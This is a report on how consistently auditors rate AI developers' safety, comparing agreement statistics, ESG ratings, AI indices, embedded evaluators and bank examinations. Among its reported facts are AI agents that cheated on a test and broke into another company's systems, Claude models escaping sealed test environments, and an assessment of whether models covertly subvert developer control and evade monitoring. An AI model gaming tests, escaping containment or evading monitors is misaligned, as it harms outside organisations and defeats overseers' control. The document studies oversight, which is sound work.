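The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two auditors reach the same finding. It can be flattering when most findings are favourable. Suppose two auditors judge the same 100 controls, such as a rule that two managers must approve each launch:

| | B: adequate | B: deficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: adequate** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **A: deficient** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
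| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 84 of the 100 controls, so raw agreement is 84%. But each auditor calls 88% of the controls adequate, so they would often agree even if each had picked 12 deficient controls at random. Both would say "adequate" 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and "deficient" 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 78.9% after rounding.

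Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these auditors achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. If they had agreed that 42 controls were adequate and 42 were deficient, and disagreed on the other 16 as before, raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would be 0.68.

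Some statisticians regard this sensitivity as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the paradox becomes evident once more than about 60% of cases fall into one category, and that the AC1 statistic is steadier. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative in one scenario with high raw agreement, while AC1 stays close to raw agreement. For the two auditors above, AC1 is about 0.80.

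AC1 is steadier than kappa, but it can be more misleading for safety audits. Suppose two other auditors rate 100 controls. Both call 90 adequate, and each calls five deficient that the other accepts. Raw agreement is 90% and AC1 is 0.89, even though the auditors found no deficiency in common, and finding deficiencies is most of the reason for hiring them. Kappa is slightly below zero, which at least gives the reader a sign of the problem.

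Reporting agreement on deficiencies separately is better still. In the original example, the auditors agreed on only 4 of the 20 controls that at least one of them called deficient. If one auditor calls a control deficient, there is a one in three chance that the other does too. For "adequate", the same figure is 91%. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, includes separate figures of this kind for "yes" and "no" ratings. Such figures are easy to calculate, and readers can understand them without knowing statistics.

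### Agreement on grades

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so an A against a B counts as heavily as an A against a D. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. It divides the average penalty for the auditors' actual disagreements by the average penalty expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1.

Suppose two auditors grade 100 items on a four-level scale, each uses every grade 25 times, and they agree on 60 items. Ordinary kappa is 0.47 no matter how far apart their grades are on the other 40. Weighted kappa, with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between grades, is 0.84 if all 40 disagreements are one grade apart and 0.36 if all are two grades apart.

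If the penalty is the gap between grades instead of its square, the weighted kappa for disagreements of one grade drops from 0.84 to 0.68. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the penalty. Weighted kappa also treats a one-grade gap as minor even when the pass threshold lies between the two grades.

### Severity and idiosyncrasy

When auditors give numerical scores, it is possible to see more of how they differ. In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish level noise from pattern noise. Level noise is the difference in raters' average severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how each rater responds to particular cases. Suppose three auditors each score developers X, Y and Z:

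| | X | Y | Z | Auditor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A** | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| **Auditor B** | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| **Auditor C** | 65 | 40 | 60 | 55 |

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. The three scores for X have a variance of 16.7, and those for Y and Z each have a variance of 66.7, so the variance between auditors averages 50. Level noise is the variance of the auditors' own averages (60, 50 and 55), which is 16.7. The remaining 33.3 is pattern noise.

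Adjusting for severity, by taking 5 points off each of A's scores and adding 5 to each of B's, makes A and B agree exactly, at 65, 55 and 45. C's scores are still 65, 40 and 60, and the pattern noise is still 33.3. C ranks Z above Y, while A and B do the reverse. With a pass threshold of 55, Y would pass with A or B but fail with C, and Z would pass only with C. The scores don't show whether C noticed something the others missed or made a mistake.

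Even this partial adjustment requires all three auditors to have scored the same developers. If X had hired only A, Y only B and Z only C, a reader would see scores of 70, 50 and 60 but could not tell whether Y was a weaker developer or had hired a severe auditor. The audits that Illinois requires will normally produce data of this kind unless someone arranges for different auditors to score the same developers.

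### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often summarise a table like this one with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of reliability. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as the ability of an instrument to distinguish between people or objects. The ICC is the variance between auditees divided by the total variance, so it is close to 1 when nearly all the variation comes from differences between auditees.

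The ICC has two common versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a difference in severity between auditors as error, and the consistency version ignores it. A and B always differ by 10 points but rank the developers identically, so the consistency ICC for A and B alone is 1. Their absolute-agreement ICC is 100 / 150, or 0.67, because the variance between the developers is 100 and the variance between the auditors is 50 (both are sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of values). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement one is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

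Which kind of agreement matters depends on how readers will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of photographs. Similar orderings may be enough to pick out the most attractive faces, but selecting every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement between raters. Laws that require a pass or a fail also need absolute agreement. So does a ranking of developers if each developer has a different auditor, because the auditors' severity then affects the order.

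With auditor C included, both versions fall to 0.40. They are equal despite the level noise in the table because, with only three developers, pattern noise alone could easily make the auditors' averages differ by this much, so the formula estimates the lasting difference in severity as zero. These nine scores are too few to establish that A would be more lenient than B or C towards a fourth developer, which is a serious limitation in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

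A published ICC can also describe the reliability of several raters' average score instead of a single rater's score. The average of A, B and C's scores has an ICC of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for a single auditor's scores. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of how clinicians score scans of repaired heel fractures, used the averaged version because more than one person was expected to score each scan. On that study's scale, averaging raises the rating from "fair" (0.40) to "good" (0.67) without making any individual auditor more reliable. For a developer with only one auditor, the 0.40 figure applies.

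Finally, the ICC depends on how much the auditees differ. If the variance between developers in the example with A and B were 10 instead of 100, the absolute-agreement ICC would drop from 0.67 to 0.17, though the auditors would still be exactly 10 points apart. A low ICC might mean that the auditors are erratic or that the leading developers are similar. A study of AI auditors should therefore also report the typical gap between auditors' scores in points.

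### Scope, measurement and weight

None of these statistics explains why auditors disagree. Berg and colleagues studied ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and divided the disagreement between rating agencies into parts that correspond closely to the parts of a rubric. Using data for 2014, they compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

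They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety, and calculated each agency's average score in each category. Then they estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. They could then calculate how much of the difference between any two agencies' ratings came from categories that only one agency covered (scope), from different scores in the categories they shared (measurement), and from different weights.

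| Source of disagreement | Average share | Equivalent in an AI audit | Part of a rubric that could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Auditors test the same safeguard in different ways | Evidence requirements and grade descriptions |
| Scope | 38% | Only one auditor examines internal use of models | The list of criteria |
| Weight | 6% | One auditor counts security twice as heavily | Weights and composite rule |

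The small share for weight held up in several checks. The shares for measurement and scope are less certain, because scope mattered as much as measurement when Berg and colleagues used a different statistical method.

Some of the measurement disagreements concerned plain facts. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board should be public record, yet the agencies' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Agreement was also lower in narrow categories than in broad ones. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy but 0.53 for environmental performance as a whole, probably because some disagreements cancel out when an agency combines its scores. Two AI auditors could likewise report similar composite ratings while disagreeing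 about most of the criteria.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. After they allowed for the company and the category, this effect explained about 15% of the variation in scores. One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies rather than categories, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects all its scores. AI auditors are organised similarly, with one team for each developer. Another is that some agencies never give a good score on a question the company has left unanswered. A rubric could set a uniform rule for such missing evidence.

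### What an advisory rubric could reduce

Weights are the easiest part to align, since a rubric only has to state them. If AI audits resemble ESG ratings, aligning weights would do little to improve agreement. This fits the earlier example, in which doubling a weight in Samadi's rubric moved the total by only about two points.

A shared list of criteria could remove much of the disagreement over scope, even if auditors may depart from it. Omitting a criterion harms comparability more than adding one, because readers can ignore an extra grade but can't supply a missing one. This is a good reason to make the list a binding minimum, even if the rest of the rubric is advisory.

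If a rubric removed all the disagreement over scope and weight among the ESG agencies but left measurement unchanged, their average correlation would improve from 0.54 to about 0.74, still far below the figure for credit ratings. This is a rough calculation that subtracts the shares of disagreement due to scope and weight.

Disagreement over measurement is harder to reduce. Evidence requirements and grade descriptions are the parts of a rubric that take the most work to write and go out of date fastest, so auditors will have the best reasons to depart from them. A rubric could limit the halo effect by having different people grade different criteria before they discuss the developer as a whole. Worked examples of each grade might bring the grades of severe and lenient auditors closer together, though pattern noise would probably be harder to reduce.

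Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and nobody would have much incentive to improve. Standardising AI audits to make them more comparable carries the same danger, though it is smaller if auditors may depart from the rubric.

However, the argument is stronger for some kinds of disagreement than for others. Berg and colleagues accept different views on scope and weight, since investors care about different things, but they see disagreement over measurement as a problem if ratings are supposed to rest on objective observations. Two AI auditors can reasonably differ on whether security matters more than transparency, but a disagreement about whether a company followed its own approval process is much harder to defend when both examined the same launch records.

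The ESG percentages may not carry over to AI. The six agencies each built their own method, while auditors who start from the same rubric would share most of their scope and weights, so their remaining disagreements would be mostly about measurement. Auditors with different access to a company could also disagree more than agencies that rely largely on public information.

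## What AI assessments show about agreement between assessors

Nobody appears to have published a study in which two independent auditors applied the same rubric to the same frontier developer. Cost is one likely reason. Another is that a developer with one favourable report gains little by opening its records to a second team that might disagree.

The closest evidence comes from researchers who score developers' public documents, panels that grade companies, specialists who investigate different questions inside the same company, and a state auditor who rechecked a city agency's work. Many of these assessors had an easier task than safety auditors will, because they worked from public documents or answered narrow questions.

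### Two people scoring the same material

The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a team of mostly university researchers scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The index has 100 one-point indicators, such as whether the company discloses what the model cost to build. Two team members independently score every indicator for every company, then discuss their disagreements and agree on a score.

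In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the two scorers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scores, with a kappa of 0.67. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they agreed on 85.3% of 1,400 scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate so far, 89.4% of 1,300 scores.

The average scores allow an estimate of kappa for the later editions. In 2025 the average was about 31 out of 100 before the companies replied. Two scorers who each gave points at that rate would agree by chance 57% of the time, which makes kappa about 0.75. The same method gives roughly 0.70 for 2024. Agreement therefore improved, but perhaps half of the rise in the raw percentage came from the scorers answering "no" more often.

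More precise wording may explain the rest. An older indicator gave a point for any clear description of several of a model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. The new version leaves scorers less to disagree about because it requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

However, the rewriting made it harder to compare one year with another. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. The average final score fell from 58 to about 41, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training. But several indicators also became stricter, and some companies stopped cooperating. Mistral lost 37 points between a year when companies submitted their own reports and a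 year when the researchers had to search for its disclosures themselves, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a change in Mistral.

With 89% agreement, the two scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. That is too few to affect whether IBM, with 95 points, ranks above xAI, with 14. It could change the order in the middle of the table, where seven companies scored between 26 and 46 and neighbours were about three points apart on average. If one scorer was more generous on eight of the 11 disputed indicators and the other on three, their totals would differ by five points.

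These scorers also worked in conditions that made agreement easier. They belonged to one team, read the same documents and answered yes-or-no questions about disclosure. For one indicator, they checked whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, the points at which it considers a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. A safety auditor would have to judge whether the thresholds are low enough and whether the company would act on them.

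In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, two assessors gave identical grades to 60% of security controls. Their weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how disagreements were penalized. Neither figure can be compared with the transparency index's 0.67, because that figure comes from yes-or-no scores.

The study settles disagreements with a rule that assessors should not treat a control as present when the evidence for it is weak. The rule should improve agreement, since both assessors would mark down the same undocumented controls. But it would also penalise a developer whose control works but leaves no record, so it may make the assessments somewhat less accurate.

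Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated AI responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.27 overall. It was lowest, at 0.09, for whether the AI kept to appropriate boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. The experts also disagreed most about the highest-stakes items.

The experts disagreed systematically. When one gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones, which the study attributes to different professional views of what an AI should do for a person in distress. If that is right, clearer wording alone would not have helped. Whoever wrote the rubric would have had to choose one view, and an expert who held another would have had good reason to depart from the rubric. Averaging the three experts' scores raises the overall ICC to about 0.52, but the average is a compromise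 that may match none of their views.

| Study | What the raters scored | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 yes-or-no scores for disclosure | 2 | 85.2%, kappa 0.67 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 scores of the same kind | 2 | 85.3% |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 scores, mostly on new indicators | 2 | 89.4% |
| AI security risk framework | 30 grades for security controls | 2 | 60%, weighted kappa 0.58 or 0.73 |
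| Mental health responses | Quality and safety of AI responses | 3 | Single-rater ICC 0.27 |

The figures are consistent with raters agreeing less as criteria require more judgement. But the studies differ in the statistics they used and in what was rated, and two of them are very small, so they don't establish how much agreement falls.

### Two searches for the same evidence

An agreement rate for scores doesn't measure differences in how assessors collect evidence, because the scorers start from evidence that somebody has already collected. Wan and colleagues in effect tested the collection step. Six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, had not submitted reports, so the team searched public sources for the answers to the 100 indicators. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched separately, under the same restrictions on sources. Members of the team then compared the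 results.

On average, the agent found more relevant information on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found more on 8. The two searches therefore differed on about 21 of the 100 indicators, roughly twice as many as the scorers later disagreed about. Finding more information does not always change a score, and an AI agent may search differently from a second human team. Still, the agent and the humans both searched public documents with the same list of questions, whereas an auditor inside a company has far more material to choose from and can read only a sample of it.

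The humans did better on topics such as training data, probably because the answers were deep in a few long documents. The agent did better on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the information was scattered across many pages. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, which the researchers needed expert knowledge to remove. The researchers combined the two sets of findings before scoring. Two auditors could also pool their findings, but comparing their scores would then no longer show how much the result depended on who did the searching.

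The companies' replies changed the scores too. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond, which often led to long exchanges by email and video call. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

When a company's score on a transparency index rises because it published something new in reply to the assessors, that is mostly a success, since the company has become more transparent. A higher grade after a reply would be harder to interpret in a safety audit, because the developer might have produced a document that the auditor had overlooked, or might simply have argued until the auditor gave way. Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more with the process scored considerably higher. If one auditor allows a week for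 replies and another allows two months, that difference could easily affect the grades more than any disagreement over the rubric. Auditors could show how much replies change the results by recording each grade before and after the developer's reply.

### A panel whose members set their own weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an advisory rubric. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives seven outside experts the same evidence about nine companies, sorted under 37 indicators in six domains. The experts grade each company from A to F in the domains they know best. They have a grading scale, but each decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the domain grades.

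Every expert receives the same evidence, so their grades can differ because of judgement or weighting, but not because they searched differently. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can measure these differences. Google DeepMind's C for its safety framework might mean that every expert gave it a C, or that half gave it a B and half a D. Even with the individual grades, a reader could not tell whether two experts disagreed about the facts or gave the same facts different weights, because the experts grade whole domains rather than indicators.

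Confidentiality may help experts grade powerful companies frankly, but the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Whoever runs a panel should at least keep the individual scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel that scored software vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. It recommends reporting how well raters agree, but could not do so for its own panel because nobody had kept those scores.

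The experts' written comments give some idea of how they used their freedom. One indicator covers military use of AI. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on such use, but the experts explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. Comments were optional, so the experts may have considered military use for the other companies without saying so. If they did not, the indicator affected Anthropic's grade but not its rivals' grades. A rule requiring a separate grade for every indicator would have shown whether they did.

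Which experts grade which domain also affects what readers can compare. If the same experts grade all nine companies in a domain, their strictness affects every company alike, so comparing companies is reasonably fair. Comparing domains is less reliable because their graders may differ in strictness. The index calls existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI, the industry's weakest domain. That may well be true, but the domain would also look weak if the panel's strictest experts graded it.

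Small differences can decide an overall grade. OpenAI scored 2.28 on the index's scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3, and its grade appears as a C in the results table but as a C+ in the text. Other companies' grades suggest that the institute rounds down, which would make OpenAI's grade a C, lower than in the previous edition. If all seven experts had graded all six domains, raising about three of OpenAI's 42 grades by one step would have lifted it to a C+. With fewer graders in each domain, even fewer changes would have been enough.

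### How the indices rank the same companies

If independent auditors rank developers similarly, readers can trust the ranking somewhat even when the grades differ. Five companies appear in all three of the transparency index, the Future of Life Institute's index and the ratings by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which cover only companies' published safety frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI, frameworks (2025) | Future of Life Institute, frameworks (2026) | Future of Life Institute, overall (2026) | Rank of the five in the transparency index (2025) |
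|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 | 4 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | 5 |

Anthropic is first and xAI last in every column, and only companies in adjacent positions swap places. Agreement is weaker among the eight companies that both the transparency index and the Future of Life Institute cover. The correlation between those two rankings is 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). DeepSeek accounts for much of the difference, ranking fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. The two ranks are compatible because DeepSeek released its model for anyone to download and disclosed details of its training hardware, but has no published safety framework.

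The two columns on safety frameworks are the most interesting comparison, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence but had its own experts do the scoring. This resembles two auditors applying the same rubric with different weights. The experts ranked the five companies in the same order as SaferAI, except for Google DeepMind and Meta.

Two things limit what this comparison shows. First, shared evidence makes agreement more likely, even where SaferAI overlooked something. Second, the two groups were partly grading different documents, because several companies revised their frameworks between the assessments. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while the institute's experts had evidence up to June 2026, by which time Anthropic had replaced that policy and withdrawn a commitment to pause development.

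The institute's reviewers and SaferAI also used evidence differently. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, but the institute's reviewers gave them a D- rather than an F, partly because the companies had dedicated safety teams. Under SaferAI's rules, a safety team that no framework mentions would receive no credit. An auditor who gave credit for one would depart from the rubric by substituting another kind of evidence.

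Assessors can rank companies similarly and still reach opposite verdicts. If a law had required a C, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have passed on the grades from the institute's experts, but all three would have missed the 50% mark in the earlier example using SaferAI's scores. Matching thresholds would be hard to set because a percentage has no natural equivalent among letter grades.

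Stelling and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind and Meta changed places. They gave Meta credit for explicit commitments to model how risks could arise and to monitor models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for wording that left it free not to act. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, considered a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI's own result was close, however. Meta scored higher on three of its four equally weighted dimensions, while Google DeepMind led by seven points on the fourth, risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35%, and cutting the other three equally, would have tied the two companies. The earlier examples suggested that changing a weight seldom moves a total far, and this change moves neither company's score by more than about a point, but a shift of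 that size can reverse the order of two developers this close.

Stelling and colleagues do not report a rate of agreement between their scorers. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This review should catch mistakes and keep the treatment of companies consistent. But a reviewer who has already seen a score of 50% may find it easier to accept than to replace, so the final agreement is weak evidence of what the four would have concluded separately.

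SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so anyone could have new assessors grade the same passages without seeing the original scores, then calculate how closely the two sets agree. This would take much less work than repeating an audit, and it would test the warning from Alaga and colleagues that criteria for safety frameworks are hard to measure objectively and might produce inconsistent scores.

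### Several assessors inside one company

Indices rely on what companies publish. In 2026, outside assessors began to see more of what happens inside the companies, but not in a way that lets readers compare the assessors' conclusions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team of three initially had two days on site and eventually had six. Pooling their efforts was probably sensible with so little time, but because they produced a single account of the incident, nobody can check whether the two organisations would have reached the same view independently.

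The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the team, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In the transparency index, by contrast, an agent found more than the humans did, but looking for a published policy is easier than working out what a large group of AI agents was trying to do.

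Wider use of AI in audits could also make agreement a less useful sign of quality. If two auditors give the same logs to the same model and it misses the same event both times, they may agree that there were no problems only because they relied on the same model. Readers would need to know which tools each auditor used and what people checked by hand.

METR is also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got out of test environments meant to be sealed and entered other organisations' systems. If METR uses similar methods in both cases, readers will have one assessor's findings about two developers, so differences in how severely assessors judge won't affect the comparison. Differences in access still could, because METR might find more at whichever company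 gives it more time and more complete records.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. All four are research organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each, and Mother Jones describes how the terms of the agreements differ.

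| Assessor | Task | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
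| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without further detail |

There is a good argument for dividing the work this way, since nobody knows where the most serious failure will occur, and four specialists who look in different places will probably find more than four who repeat the same test. OpenAI says each assessor gets the internal resources its evaluation needs. A company that wants to find its own weaknesses may well learn more from breadth than from a measure of agreement.

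But the four reports will provide little evidence of how far assessors agree. If Transluce finds serious gaps and Goodfire finds nothing alarming, both could be right. Even where the tasks overlap, the results may not be comparable. Apollo and METR will both look at whether OpenAI can detect misbehaviour by its models, but METR will focus on one large training run, while Apollo will see selected models and saved versions from training. If they disagree, the cause could be differences in the models, the evidence or the assessors.

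Apollo's task comes nearest to having a rubric. It will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI could ask METR to assess the last claim as well, using the same models and records. That would give readers one direct comparison without repeating the whole assessment. The two would first have to agree on what counts as a "strong" test or as detectable reasoning, or else report how each interpreted those terms.

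The publication terms create another difficulty. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

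These terms are better than a right to suppress findings in silence, but two assessors could still learn the same fact and publish different reports, because one found a supporting document and the other had only an employee's word. A reader would see a disagreement even though the assessors privately agreed. Removing the evidence also prevents a second party from repeating the analysis from the published report, even if the conclusion remains.

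Critics have focused on how much OpenAI controls. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and both Zvi and Mother Jones argue that the agreements fall short of this. Zvi nonetheless welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Mother Jones is more hostile, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The variation in terms also makes the assessments harder to compare, because readers can't make the same allowance for limited access with all four assessors.

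Comparing developers will be harder still. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has named Accenture, a consulting firm and existing business partner, as its first embedded evaluator, and says that evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. If Accenture and Apollo both report no serious problem, their statements will come from different kinds of organisation with different questions, access and publication rules.

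### A second look at the same companies

In a rare case, two public bodies checked compliance with the same law, New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products. The audits measure only whether a tool favours some groups over others by race and gender.

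The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, the department missed all 17 possible violations mentioned earlier and found only one itself. If that is right, the two bodies shared at most one finding out of about 18.

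This evidence concerns how two reviewers checked employers' compliance, and it doesn't show whether two bias auditors would calculate the same result for one hiring tool. A possible violation may also turn out not to be one. Even so, the gap is large for a law whose requirements an outsider can often check, such as posting an audit on the employer's website.

The reviewers' motives and effort probably explain much of the difference. The Comptroller's team was looking for what the department had missed, and DLA Piper notes that the team also criticised the department's handling of complaints. The department has since committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which would be surprising if it believed it had only read the law differently. This suggests that at least part of the difference came from how hard each had looked.

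## What bank examination shows about consistent ratings

In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns examining thousands of banks and rate them on the same scale, so researchers have been able to measure whether one group is stricter. The AI assessments described so far include no case where independent examiners repeatedly grade the same institution with the same rubric.

### From examination to rating

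Between visits, supervisors follow a bank through the financial statements it files every quarter. Examiners visit every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small. They check the statements, review the loans, read internal documents and meet the managers. The team then grades six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

- capital, the bank's own funds that can absorb losses;
- asset quality, which is mostly a question of whether borrowers will repay;
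- management;
- earnings;
- liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back;
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a sudden change in interest rates.

Each grade and the composite rating run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A composite of 1 or 2 means that supervisors have few significant concerns. They call a bank with a composite of 4 or 5 a problem bank.

Examiners form the composite rating by judgement rather than by averaging. Suppose a bank gets a 3 for management and a 1 for everything else. The average is 1.33, but an examiner who expects the managers to damage the rest of the bank could give a composite of 2 or 3. A colleague who thinks the strong capital makes up for the weak management might give a 1. Disagreements between bank examiners therefore show how far ratings can diverge even when everyone follows the rubric.

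A bank with a worse composite rating pays more to insure its deposits, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses the rating to set the premium. A worse rating can also limit what the bank may do, because supervisors consider it when they decide whether the bank may merge, open branches or join government support programmes. The central bank considers it before lending to the bank. If examiners find serious problems, supervisors can remove the bank's senior managers, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop a practice.

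### A rotation that separates the examiner from the bank

Agencies' average ratings don't show which agency is strictest, because banks have some choice of supervisor. A bank can take a national charter, which puts it under the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or a state charter. If one agency's banks have worse ratings, the agency may be stricter or its banks may be weaker.

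The Riegle Act of 1994 accidentally gave researchers a way around this problem. It was meant to spare state-chartered banks from having both a state and a federal examination in the same year, so state and federal examiners began to take turns. The Federal Reserve takes the federal turn for banks that are members of its system, and the FDIC takes it for the rest. Since the turns follow the calendar, a bank should not be in systematically worse condition when federal examiners visit than when state examiners do.

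Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state ratings of the same banks. Their April 2013 working paper, which gives the method and results in detail, covers about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. The sample includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because banks with worse ratings leave the rotation. It also excludes the roughly 10% of banks that showed no sign of rotating.

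The groups looked much alike at the outset. Banks that began under the FDIC had an average rating of 1.54, and those that began under a state in the same part of the programme had an average of 1.55. The main regression was:

rating = b × (1 if a federal agency led the examination, 0 if a state did) + bank effect + quarter effect + error

The bank effect absorbs everything permanent about a bank, such as a cautious founder or a risky location. The quarter effect absorbs whatever happens to all banks at once, such as a recession. The coefficient b then measures how much worse the same bank's rating tends to be when a federal agency leads.

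Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.095, with a standard error of 0.011. This is equivalent to federal examiners giving a rating one notch worse than state examiners would have given in nine or ten of every 100 examinations. Because ratings rarely change, even this difference is about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating over time. When the regression also allowed for the bank's size, capital and profits, the estimate fell only to 0.081.

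Federal examiners were stricter on all six components. The gap was widest for management, at 0.119, and narrowest for liquidity, at 0.057. Agarwal and colleagues say management probably leaves examiners the most discretion. This fits the AI studies, where raters seemed to agree less on criteria that required more judgement.

The difference is easier to see in the changes of rating:

| Who alternated | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
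|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the rotation | 62% | 45% |

According to the published abstract, federal agencies downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently". In the 2013 table, the ratio is 1.6 to 1 for all banks and 2.2 to 1 for downgrades to a 3 or worse, the ratings at which supervisors start to worry. The gap was therefore widest where the rating had the most serious consequences.

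State examiners partly reversed this strictness. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 at a federal examination and improved by 0.05 at the state examination that followed. A reader who saw only the ratings might think the bank kept getting into trouble and recovering, when part of the movement came from the change of examiner.

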